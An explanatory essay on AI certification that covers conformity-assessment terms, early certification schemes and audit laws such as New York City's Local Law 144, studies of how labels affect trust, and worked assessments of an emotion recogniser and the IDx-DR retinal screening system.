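# Certifying AI Systems: First Efforts, What a Certificate Guarantees, and the Responsibility Gap

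## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certifying an AI system means confirming in writing, after an independent assessment, that the system or the organisation behind it meets stated requirements. Regulators and buyers have long asked for such certificates for aircraft, electrical appliances and food, and people who work on AI have adopted the vocabulary almost unchanged. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), better known as ISO/IEC 17000, defines its terms. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish international standards, which are agreed documents that set out requirements or methods.

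### First, second and third parties

The broadest term in the dictionary is conformity assessment, which covers any procedure for showing that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC divide it according to who does the work. A first party is the organisation that provides the thing under assessment, for example a software company that tests its own product. A second party has an interest in using it, for example a customer who inspects a supplier before signing a contract. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the thing assessed. The category depends on who controls the work, so a consultant from another firm who audits a company's product on the company's behalf and under its direction is doing first-party work.

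In ISO/IEC vocabulary, only a third party can certify. A first party's formal statement that its product meets the requirements is called a declaration, and there is no term for a second party's statement. Everyday usage is looser. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a survey of early programmes, counts "self-certification" as a form of certification, and the word also appears in the title of *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). In ISO/IEC terms, both mean self-assessment, perhaps followed by a declaration.

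Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, consider a declaration suitable where a faulty product would do little damage, or where authorities can punish the supplier or pull the product from the market. Certification may give buyers more confidence because the certification body, which carries out the assessment and issues the certificate, has to decide free of commercial pressure. Buyers then need to trust the certification body. Accreditation is formal recognition, usually by a national body, that a certification body is competent and impartial for a given task.

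### From requirement to certificate

In a hypothetical example, a software company trains a tool on old job applications and recruiters' verdicts on them. Employers use the tool to sort new applications into "invite" and "decline". The company is the tool's provider, and an employer who uses it is a deployer.

The chain starts with a requirement, for example that the tool must recognise qualified women as reliably as qualified men. Nobody can test this requirement until someone chooses a metric, the quantity to measure. The metric could be the share of qualified applicants whom the tool invites, calculated separately for women and men. Someone must then set a threshold, the value at which the tool passes. For example, the tool might pass if the two shares differ by no more than five percentage points.

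Next the assessor gathers evidence. A laboratory feeds the tool applications from 500 men and 500 women whom a panel of recruiters has judged qualified. The tool invites 440 of the men (88%) and 425 of the women (85%), a gap of three percentage points. An inspector might also examine the training data and use professional judgement to assess its quality, and an auditor might check the company's records to see whether it handled complaints as its own rules require.

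After a good test result, someone at the certification body still has to review whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient, including whether the 1,000 applications used to test the tool resembled those it will process in use. They then decide whether the evidence demonstrates that the tool meets the requirement. If it does, the body issues a certificate with a scope. For the sorting tool, the scope might be version 2.1, used on English-language applications for warehouse jobs. This reflects the tool's intended purpose, which is the use and conditions for which the provider supplies it. The certificate would not cover an employer's use of the tool on applications from surgeons. ISO/IEC note that the assurance a certificate conveys does not, by itself, create a legal guarantee.

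The next step is surveillance, which means repeating some or all of the checks to see whether the certificate still holds. If the laboratory finds a gap of eight points a year later, the certification body can withdraw the certificate or suspend it until the provider repairs the tool. A certification scheme is the rulebook for the whole process, and it sets out what the body assesses, against which requirements and by what method.

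Even if everyone along this chain does honest work, the certificate can leave out what a buyer needs to know. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough. The test of the sorting tool has similar gaps. The metric above compares women with men, so it would not reveal that a tool declines most applicants over fifty. It also relies on the recruiters' panel to determine who is qualified, so it would not reveal a prejudice that the panel and the tool share.

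Cihon and colleagues call this failure "means-ends decoupling", where the provider meets the criteria but doing so does not achieve the scheme's purpose. They distinguish it from "symbol-substance decoupling", where the certificate is false because the provider never met the criteria. Stricter auditing helps only against false certificates, so fixing means-ends decoupling requires better criteria.

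### What a certificate can be about

A certificate could cover things other than the sorting tool. The tool's provider might obtain four different certificates, and a job applicant who saw one mentioned on a website would have trouble telling which it was.

| Object of the certificate | What the assessor examines | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A system | The tool's behaviour, data and software | How other versions behave, or the same version in another use |
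| A management system | How the company assigns duties, assesses risks and corrects mistakes | Whether the sorting tool, or any other product, works |
| A development process | How the team collected data, trained the tool and tested it | Whether careful work led to a good result |
| A person | The knowledge and skill of a developer or auditor | What that person does at work, and what the employer permits |

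Management system certificates are the easiest to misunderstand, because a company can hold one for "AI" without any assessor having measured what its AI does. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certification against it is voluntary, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that such a certificate shows that a company has a documented, audited process for finding and treating risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that controls physical machinery, likewise says that a certificate does not show that a system is safe or secure in operation.

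There is still a case for management system certificates. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of the German accreditation body DAkkS, points out that there are no agreed methods for checking some technical properties of complex models directly. A well-run company can at least monitor the conditions under which it uses such a model and control some of its inputs and outputs, which limits the damage from behaviour it did not predict. For opaque models, the paper calls management system certificates "the only trust anchor available". That is a good reason to want a certificate, but an employer cannot learn from it whether the gap between women and men is three points or thirty.

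Even when a certificate covers a system, the system can be confused with the model inside it. The model is the part that learned from data. The system also includes the data feed, the screen that shows the recruiter the result, and the recruiter's habits in using it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that assessors should evaluate deployed systems and not models alone. The sorting tool illustrates why, since its model does different kinds of harm depending on whether a recruiter rereads every declined application or the employer's software sends rejection letters automatically.

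People can already earn certificates through courses, and Cihon and colleagues list Finland's public programme Elements of AI as one example. In 2021 they found certification programmes and proposals for systems, individuals and organisations, but none for the management of development processes.

### Why buyers want certificates

The economic argument goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers can tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") but buyers cannot. Both kinds of car therefore sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars on offer falls.

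In his example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car should be sold, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of the price. So no buyer accepts any price, and the market disappears.

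Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors. Stahl and Strausz (2017) write that sellers who cannot credibly convey the quality of their goods create demand for independent certifiers.

AI systems fit the pattern well because much of what matters about them is not visible in use. An employer, for example, never meets the good applicants whom the sorting tool rejected. Cihon and colleagues distinguish properties that outsiders can detect only over many observations, such as bias, from those that require inside information, such as how thoroughly the provider tested the tool. An assessor can collect those observations and ask to see the test records, but a single customer can seldom do either.

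*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a quality mark changes what people choose, using an artificial market with 330 participants. Over 30 rounds, participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons", 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label on each system. All the good systems were labeled as highly accurate, but so were one third of the lemons. Those lemons represented systems that do well on a benchmark but badly in the real world.

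When six of the ten systems were lemons, choosing one with a high label raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%. Participants used the labels to avoid most lemons, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons on the market. The labels helped less when nine of the ten systems were lemons, because only one in four systems with a high label was good. Another group had full information about quality but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, so a lack of information is not the only thing that keeps people from using good systems.

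The experimenters issued these labels themselves, and every label was accurate, if incomplete. A real certification body must deal with sellers who want a better label than they deserve. Evidence from another field is moderately encouraging. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies followed the certified practices more often and that these practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to apply for certification.

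### Why learned systems are harder to certify

Most of the AI systems now in question use machine learning. Programmers of ordinary software write the rules that the computer follows, but in machine learning they write a procedure that derives the rules from examples. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) explains that this procedure produces a model that solves the task, rather than solving it directly.

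This removes the link between requirements and code that assessors depend on. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that in aviation, developers must be able to trace every line of code on board to a requirement, and every requirement to code. If a conventional sorting tool contained the rule "decline anyone with a gap of more than a year in their career", an assessor could find it and object. A learned tool may follow the same rule without containing any line that expresses it. Developers can still connect a requirement to training data or test cases, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), but typically not to the part of the model that fulfils it. This lets them show that the tool handled particular cases properly, but not that it will handle all of them.

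The requirements themselves are also incomplete, and better drafting would not fix this. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) observes that developers often turn to machine learning because the problem is too complex for anyone to formulate and solve by hand. An employer who could state exactly what makes a good warehouse worker would hardly need a learned tool. Without that definition, the tool learns from recruiters' past decisions, and it may learn something that nobody meant to teach. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, stresses that a learned system can work as its developers trained it to and still not work as they intended.

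Tambon and colleagues argue that the specification must therefore cover the data and the learning process, which is why they found most earlier software standards inapplicable. Assessors have to ask where the training examples came from and whether they resemble the cases the system will meet. In Adel and colleagues' example from navigation at sea, a model that learned to recognise ships from images taken in the Antarctic may fail in warm waters, even with identical code, because the vessels and the light are different.

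Certification also has to account for changes after the assessment. A provider can alter the sorting tool's behaviour by retraining it on this year's applications, without changing its code, and applicants can change how they write while the tool stays the same. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that EU law combines an assessment before sale with monitoring afterwards, and has a separate rule for "substantial modifications", which are changes large enough to require a new assessment.

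Tambon and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no certification method, in the strict third-party sense, yet existed for software built on machine learning. Kuch and Kirmes hold that the procedures are largely in place, since certification bodies know how to audit a company, review evidence and issue or withdraw a certificate. But the two judgements are closer than they seem, because Kuch and Kirmes find that agreed metrics and thresholds are missing, for instance for how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, or at what point a model counts as robust (able to keep working when conditions vary).

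A certificate raises questions of responsibility because it gives people grounds to rely on a system whose individual outputs nobody chose. If the sorting tool rejects an excellent applicant, no developer, recruiter or assessor decided to reject her, and it may be unclear whether anyone is to blame. Philosophers call this difficulty the responsibility gap.

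## Which AI certificates exist so far?

In spring 2021, Cihon and colleagues counted seven AI certification programmes, most of them still plans. The European Commission had outlined its scheme in a white paper. IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, was developing a quality mark. Australia's chief scientist had proposed a "Turing Certification" in 2018, but it had not been publicly discussed since 2019. Danish business and consumer groups were drafting a label for IT security and data ethics, and Queen's University in Canada had announced a two-day course for executives but had not yet run it. Malta had opened a national scheme in summer 2020, but nobody had applied. Only Elements of AI, a Finnish online course, had reached many people, with over 500,000 sign-ups.

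The Commission's white paper has since led to a binding law, the EU AI Act. IEEE's mark went into use as CertifAIEd, the Danish label launched later in 2021 as the D-seal, and Elements of AI continued. Malta replaced its scheme with a broader one, and the Turing Certification remained a proposal.

### Certificates for systems

Malta had the most ambitious of the early schemes. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) call it the first legal framework for AI assurance that a national authority had put into practice. Three of them held senior posts at that authority, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority.

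The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), published for consultation, describe a two-stage process. The authority first examines the application and checks whether the people behind it are reputable. If satisfied, it sends a letter of intent. The applicant then hires a systems auditor from the authority's register, who gives an opinion on whether the system meets "reasonable standards" for its purpose, its features and the ways it can fail. The authority reviews that opinion and decides whether to grant a certificate, which lasts two years.

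According to Cihon and colleagues, most applicants also had to build two pieces of software into their systems. One was a "harness", which controls what happens when the system fails in a specified way. For example, a harness might stop the sorting tool from the previous section when it receives an application in a language it wasn't trained on. The other was a "forensic node", a log of the system's activity stored physically in Malta so investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

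The scheme was voluntary by design. Ellul and colleagues argue that nobody can draw a clear line between AI and other software, and that compulsory audits for all AI would burden harmless products. Their example is a program that learns a person's sleeping patterns to save energy at home, where a bias towards that person is welcome. Lending decisions, by contrast, should be free of discrimination whether a person or a program makes them, and the US Congress passed a law against discrimination in lending in 1974 that did not refer to any technology. Ellul and colleagues would therefore let the authorities for finance, health and other sectors decide when an audit is compulsory.

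The authority did find customers for its audits when other regulators required them. Malta's financial regulator required them for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority for the national COVID-19 tracing app. The lack of applications for the AI certificate in spring 2021 proves little by itself, since the scheme was then less than a year old. But the OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists the programme as inactive and complete.

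Its successor, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, covers software in general, with AI as one of four special domains. A company that assesses itself receives an "acknowledgment". One that completes a technology review, or a stay in the authority's sandbox (a supervised setting for testing new products), receives a "mark of credit". Only the highest level of assessment leads to certification. The authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 counts ten active sandbox applications across all technologies.

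In Austria, the initiative came from TÜV Austria, a private inspection and certification company, which began work in 2019 with machine learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter et al., 2021) presents the resulting audit catalogue, which has about 200 requirements on software security, on data and models, and on ethics and data protection. Applicants receive the requirements but not the auditors' instructions on what counts as proof. The auditors review documents, interview the people responsible and inspect test reports and measurements. A certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year and after major changes.

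Winter and colleagues sort applications into four levels by the worst harm a failure could do. Level 1 applications pose no risk to living beings, confidential data or ethical values. Level 2 allows for limited, temporary injury, or for ethical violations "without identifiable harm to actual persons". At level 3 someone could die or suffer lifelong restrictions, and at level 4 many people could. The 2021 catalogue covered only levels 1 and 2, so the certificate was available mainly for low-risk systems. The sorting tool would fit level 2 badly, because a qualified woman whom it wrongly rejects is an actual person who suffers identifiable harm.

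The catalogue also doesn't clearly separate certifying a system from certifying the process behind it. Winter and colleagues hold that nobody can prove mathematically that a learned model is correct, so their auditors examine the data and algorithms that produced it. They add that checking that a process exists is often more useful than verifying that it is correct. They do require a test on representative data, and TÜV Austria has since given such tests a larger role. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) requires a statistical definition of the cases the system is meant for, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a test on independently drawn cases.

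TÜV Austria's auditors have assessed several systems in production. They found data leakage, where information from the test cases slips into training and makes the results look better than they are. Other developers had poorly defined the cases their system was meant to handle, neglected biases, or had no way to notice when the incoming data changed. Finding such basic errors is useful even if the certificate itself persuades no one. TÜV Austria still limits the certificate to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the right answers attached. That covers the sorting tool but excludes most chatbots and AI agents (systems that take many steps toward a goal without approval for each one), because their training also relies on other methods.

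IEEE's CertifAIEd is an ethics certificate covering transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. In 2021, IEEE had not yet decided whether an auditor would check applicants' claims. By October 2024, auditors were doing so. TÜV SÜD's *Certification of ethics in AI applications IEEE CertifAIEd* (2024) announces the first certificate the German company issued under the scheme, to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose software automates customs clearance.

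Denzel, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, find the IEEE programme detailed about processes but vague about how to test a system. They have an interest in saying so, since they were building their own scheme at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the Swiss company CertX. They derived more than 230 objectives, and about 250 ways to show that a system meets them, from 38 regulations, standards and guidelines. One of their metrics for reliability is the expected calibration error, which compares a system's confidence with how often it is right. Suppose the sorting tool is 90% confident in its verdicts on a group of applicants, but only 70% of those verdicts are right. The gap is 20 percentage points, and the metric averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. The team demonstrated the workflow on a model that classifies images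 of skin lesions and tried out its methods on systems from industrial partners, but the scheme was still in development in 2024.

Singapore's government released AI Verify in 2022, a software toolkit with which companies test their own models for fairness, robustness and explainability and answer questions about their processes. It produces a report but has no pass mark and issues no certificate, so it counts here as a self-assessment. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a voluntary standard for rating fairness in 2023. The assessor estimates the risk of bias, then chooses metrics and thresholds, then tests the system. Developers can follow these steps themselves or bring in an outside auditor.

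AIUC-1 appeared in 2025 and is aimed at AI agents. Its issuer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up that combines certification with insurance. The criteria cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A certificate lasts a year, but testers repeat the technical tests every quarter because both agents and the attacks on them change quickly. Insurance gives the issuer a reason to be strict, since it has to pay for the damage if it certifies unreliable agents. However, the issuer also benefits from certifying many agents, since each is a potential customer.

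### Certificates for processes and management

In summer 2021 France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, introduced a certificate for development processes, the kind missing from that spring's survey. It covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI systems. For the sorting tool, an LNE auditor would examine how the team selects training data and decides that a new version is ready, but would not assess version 2.1 itself. The certificate suits a company that releases a new version every month, since it need not lapse with each release.

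ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is even more general and applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Large technology companies have adopted it. Amazon's cloud division announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced one in January 2025.

The company sets its own targets, so such a certificate shows nothing about how a given system behaves. The standard requires a policy on AI, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by management. It also lists controls, and a company may leave one out if it justifies the omission. It prescribes no metric or threshold. Suppose one company decides that its sorting tool may invite qualified men and women at rates up to three percentage points apart, and a second allows a gap of thirty. If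 both record their reasons, check the gap on schedule and act when it exceeds their own limit, both can pass this part of the audit, and their certificates will look the same.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from a working group of academics, companies and non-profits, criticises early drafts of AI management standards for regulating how an organisation makes decisions without settling whether the aim is safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group thinks governments, not standards bodies, should settle the aim. It warns that purchasers cannot compare certificates until governments do so.

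The same group attributes the slow growth of certification partly to weak demand. Certification bodies must develop schemes and train auditors before they earn anything, and they will not invest unless they expect customers. *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, which describes a pilot in the financial industry, proposes third-party certification of systems until regulation catches up. But Malta's experience suggests that regulation itself may create the demand.

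### New York City's audit law

New York City created demand for AI audits with Local Law 144, passed in 2021. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it that July, after two rounds of draft rules.

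The law does not lead to a certificate, but it does fix the metric, which few voluntary schemes do. The auditor first computes a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is then the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

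Suppose 2,000 men and 1,500 women apply, and the tool advances 800 of the men (40%) and 420 of the women (28%). The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, every impact ratio is 1. But the twenty highest scores could all belong to men, so an employer who interviews only the top twenty would interview no women.

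The law also sets no minimum ratio. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool scores 0.70, or even 0.30, complies once it publishes the figure, though it may still be sued under other laws. Publicity was meant to put pressure on employers. The ratio also does not account for who is qualified, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability.

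Very few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices the law requires. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit report. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the city's rules, which apply only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several has no duty to publish, and outsiders cannot see how much the recruiters rely on it. The study's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit report could mean either compliance or a violation.

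Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools. Auditors also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

The New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved, let alone that its audit is missing. The comptroller's staff also placed test calls to 311, the city's information line, and three quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential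 cases among the same companies.

The impact ratio is a crude metric, but a better one would not have fixed these problems, because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them and the city rarely checked. A simple remedy would be to require every employer that uses a screening tool to register it, including those that consider themselves exempt, so that missing audits become visible.

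### How labels change people's trust

Voluntary certificates depend on buyers and users who care about them. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, using a real label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. Respondents reported more trust in AI and more willingness to use it when it carried the label, in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. They wanted labels more when the stakes were high. In the interviews, the label eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than doubts about how well the AI performs.

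The respondents judged descriptions and had nothing to lose, so the study measures what people say about labels. It also cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved, because there was no system, good or bad, behind the label. The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, described in the previous section, is less limited in both respects because its participants had to choose between good and bad systems.

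Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect in *In Seal We Trust?*. Seals raised trust in an AI system only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, with no increase overall. Participants said they most wanted verification of the system itself, although they understood seals of that kind least. An unknown certification body may therefore gain little from a rigorous scheme at first, while a well-known one can make a weak scheme seem credible.

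## How do assessors decide that a system is good enough?

A certification body has to answer yes or no, but tests produce figures, such as an accuracy of 85% or a gap of three percentage points. So someone has to decide which figures matter and how good they must be. Those decisions depend partly on facts about the system and partly on how much harm people will accept and who would suffer it.

### From a requirement to a number

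*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes the process step by step. The catalogue, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS first published in German in 2021, divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, autonomy and control, and safety and security. The assessor first rates each dimension low, medium or high according to how much damage a failure in it could do. Dimensions rated low need no further work. Reliability can never be rated low, because if a system's mistakes did no damage, a program that gave random answers would do just as well.

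For each remaining dimension, the assessor identifies the risks and sets an objective for how much risk may remain. The assessor then turns the objective into a set of criteria, where possible using a metric with a "target interval", the range in which its value must fall. The assessor examines the evidence, such as test results and the developer's precautions, only after setting these criteria. Finally, the assessor judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable and weighs the dimensions against each other, since more transparency, for example, can help attackers.

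For the sorting tool from the first section, the objective might be that qualified women do not lose out because they are women. The metric was the share of qualified applicants whom the tool invites, and the threshold was a gap of five percentage points between women and men. Each step involves a value judgment. Comparing women with men prioritizes sex discrimination over other forms, such as age discrimination. A five-point limit allows the tool to reject up to five more of every 100 qualified women than of every 100 qualified men, and the test data cannot show whether that gap is acceptable.

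Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that translating a goal such as "customer satisfaction" into figures always loses something. They recommend using as many metrics as possible, so that developers do not tune a system to a single one.

The catalogue deliberately contains no thresholds, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word can be allowed more mistakes than software that verifies signatures on contracts. Developers must choose their own target intervals and justify them in detail. A system that misses a target does not automatically fail, since the assessor only has to record the shortfall and take it into account. This flexibility lets assessors use the catalogue for almost any machine-learning system, but it also allows two assessors to reach opposite verdicts from the same figures.

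### Assessing an emotion recogniser

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) applies the catalogue to RIOT, an interactive film installation by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The software came from EmoPy, an open-source project whose developers had stopped working on it.

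The researchers rated four of the six dimensions as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. They worked mainly from existing documents. Reliability looked certifiable with better testing and documentation. Fairness did not, because the documents defined neither the groups to compare nor a metric for comparing them. The researchers therefore did not calculate any fairness metric, according to a shorter paper by the same team, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025). They also found that the catalogue offers little guidance on how to answer its questions.

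With no developers left to fix these problems, the team rebuilt the recogniser and assessed it again. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes this second round. The baseline, a rebuilt copy of the original, classified 53.88% of the images correctly. For each image, the model assigns a probability to each of the four emotions and answers with the most probable one. Further tests found that the baseline's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, was only about 27%, a weakness that the accuracy figure did not show.

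The team also measured entropy, which shows how evenly the model spreads its probabilities:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

If the model puts all its probability on one emotion, the entropy is 0. If it gives each emotion 25%, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.386. The baseline's entropy was 1.38, so its answers were barely more probable than the alternatives.

The team then built a larger network, added a third set of photographs, and trained the model on images altered to simulate bad lighting, headscarves and other difficulties. They also labeled the images by gender, race and age group to compare results. The original training images had no such labels, so the team generated the labels with FairFace, software that estimates these characteristics from a face. The new model passed in both dimensions.

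| Result for the new model | Limit in the paper | The team's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 68.19% | At least 60% | Target met |
| Confidence of 78.7%, entropy of 0.53 | None | Substantial improvement |
| Gap of 3.56 points between women and men | None | Acceptable |
| Gap of up to 7.85 points between racial groups | None | Acceptable |
| Accuracy of 45.61% for people aged 70 and over | None | Known limitation, outside the main target audience |
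| Accuracy of 54.89% on blurred images | None | Acceptable, since the operator can prevent blur |

### Does the verdict hold up?

The people who built the model also set the limits, and they give no reason for the minimum of 60%. It may well be reasonable, since random guessing among four emotions would be right 25% of the time and a mistake only sends the film down the wrong path. But Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to give such reasons, and without them a minimum of 70%, which the model would have failed, is just as defensible. The team's paper also does not say whether they chose 60% before or after measuring 68.19%.

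The improvement over the baseline is also hard to interpret, because the team tested the two models on different data. The new data included the third set of photographs and half as many calm faces, so some of the 14-point rise may come from easier images.

There is no stated limit on how much accuracy may differ between racial groups. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people and about 62% for Black people, so the model made roughly a quarter more mistakes on Black faces. Whether that matters depends on the use. The gap does little harm when a viewer is shown the wrong scene, but it would be hard to defend in a system that helps police decide whom to question.

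The verdict is weakest for older people. Accuracy exceeded 68% for people under 70 but was 45.61% for those aged 70 and over. The team nevertheless concludes that demographic gaps stay within acceptable bounds "across all tested categories". It left this gap alone because it could not find more training images of older people and because they are not the installation's main audience. The lack of images explains why the team could not fix the problem, but it does not make the result acceptable. Limiting the intended audience is legitimate, since every certificate has a scope, but the scope should then explicitly exclude people aged 70 and over. The team does say that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses.

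The treatment of blurred images is more convincing. The operator of an installation controls the camera and the lighting, but has much less control over visitors' ages.

The rise in confidence is also a doubtful improvement, because confidence should match accuracy, a property called calibration. The baseline was about 27% confident and right about 54% of the time, so it was badly underconfident. The new model was 78.7% confident and right 68.19% of the time, so it was overconfident by about ten points. That gap is smaller, but overconfidence is usually more dangerous. If an operator asks a person to check every answer below a certain confidence, an underconfident model creates unnecessary work, while an overconfident one lets mistakes through.

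The likely cause is that the new model gives unfamiliar faces a level of confidence that only its training images justify. It was right on 78.75% of those images, almost exactly its stated confidence. Confidence alone is a poor target because a developer can raise it to 100% without making any answer more accurate. The expected calibration error, which the Swiss scheme in the previous section uses, would have revealed the problem. If the 78.7% is an average over all test images, that error is at least ten points, because the metric doesn't let mismatches in opposite directions cancel out. Poretschkin and colleagues list unrealistic estimates of uncertainty as a separate risk.

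The exercise was still useful. Testing exposed a weakness that a document review had missed, and the need for a fairness metric led the team to look for groups the model served badly. The researchers state clearly that they assessed their own system. They did not have time to examine two other medium-risk dimensions, data protection and "autonomy and control".

### Pass marks agreed in advance

A medical trial shows how a developer can restrict its own later choices. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. In an ordinary doctor's office, the AI system IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor reading them, whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

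In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease it looks for whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without that disease whom it clears. Before the trial, the team discussed pass marks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and set them at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

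Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the safety criterion. A patient the system misses may go untreated, while a healthy patient it refers gets an unnecessary appointment, where a specialist can correct the mistake. With a pass mark of 85%, a system can be approved even if it misses 15 out of every 100 people with the disease. This is easier to defend because, in earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases.

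The team could fully analyse results from 819 of the 900 people enrolled. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis on its own in any field of medicine. The maker accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Developers of newer systems have run similar trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three, with more than 1,200 patients in total, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

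The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial and, like any developer, had a motive to find that its product worked. But it could not adjust the system or the pass marks during the trial. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the patients' eyes without seeing IDx-DR's output.

The formal statistical test was less strict than these pass marks. Because a trial of this size leaves room for chance, the results only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Forty patients lacked a complete grading from the reading centre. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the pass mark of 85% but still high enough to pass the formal test.

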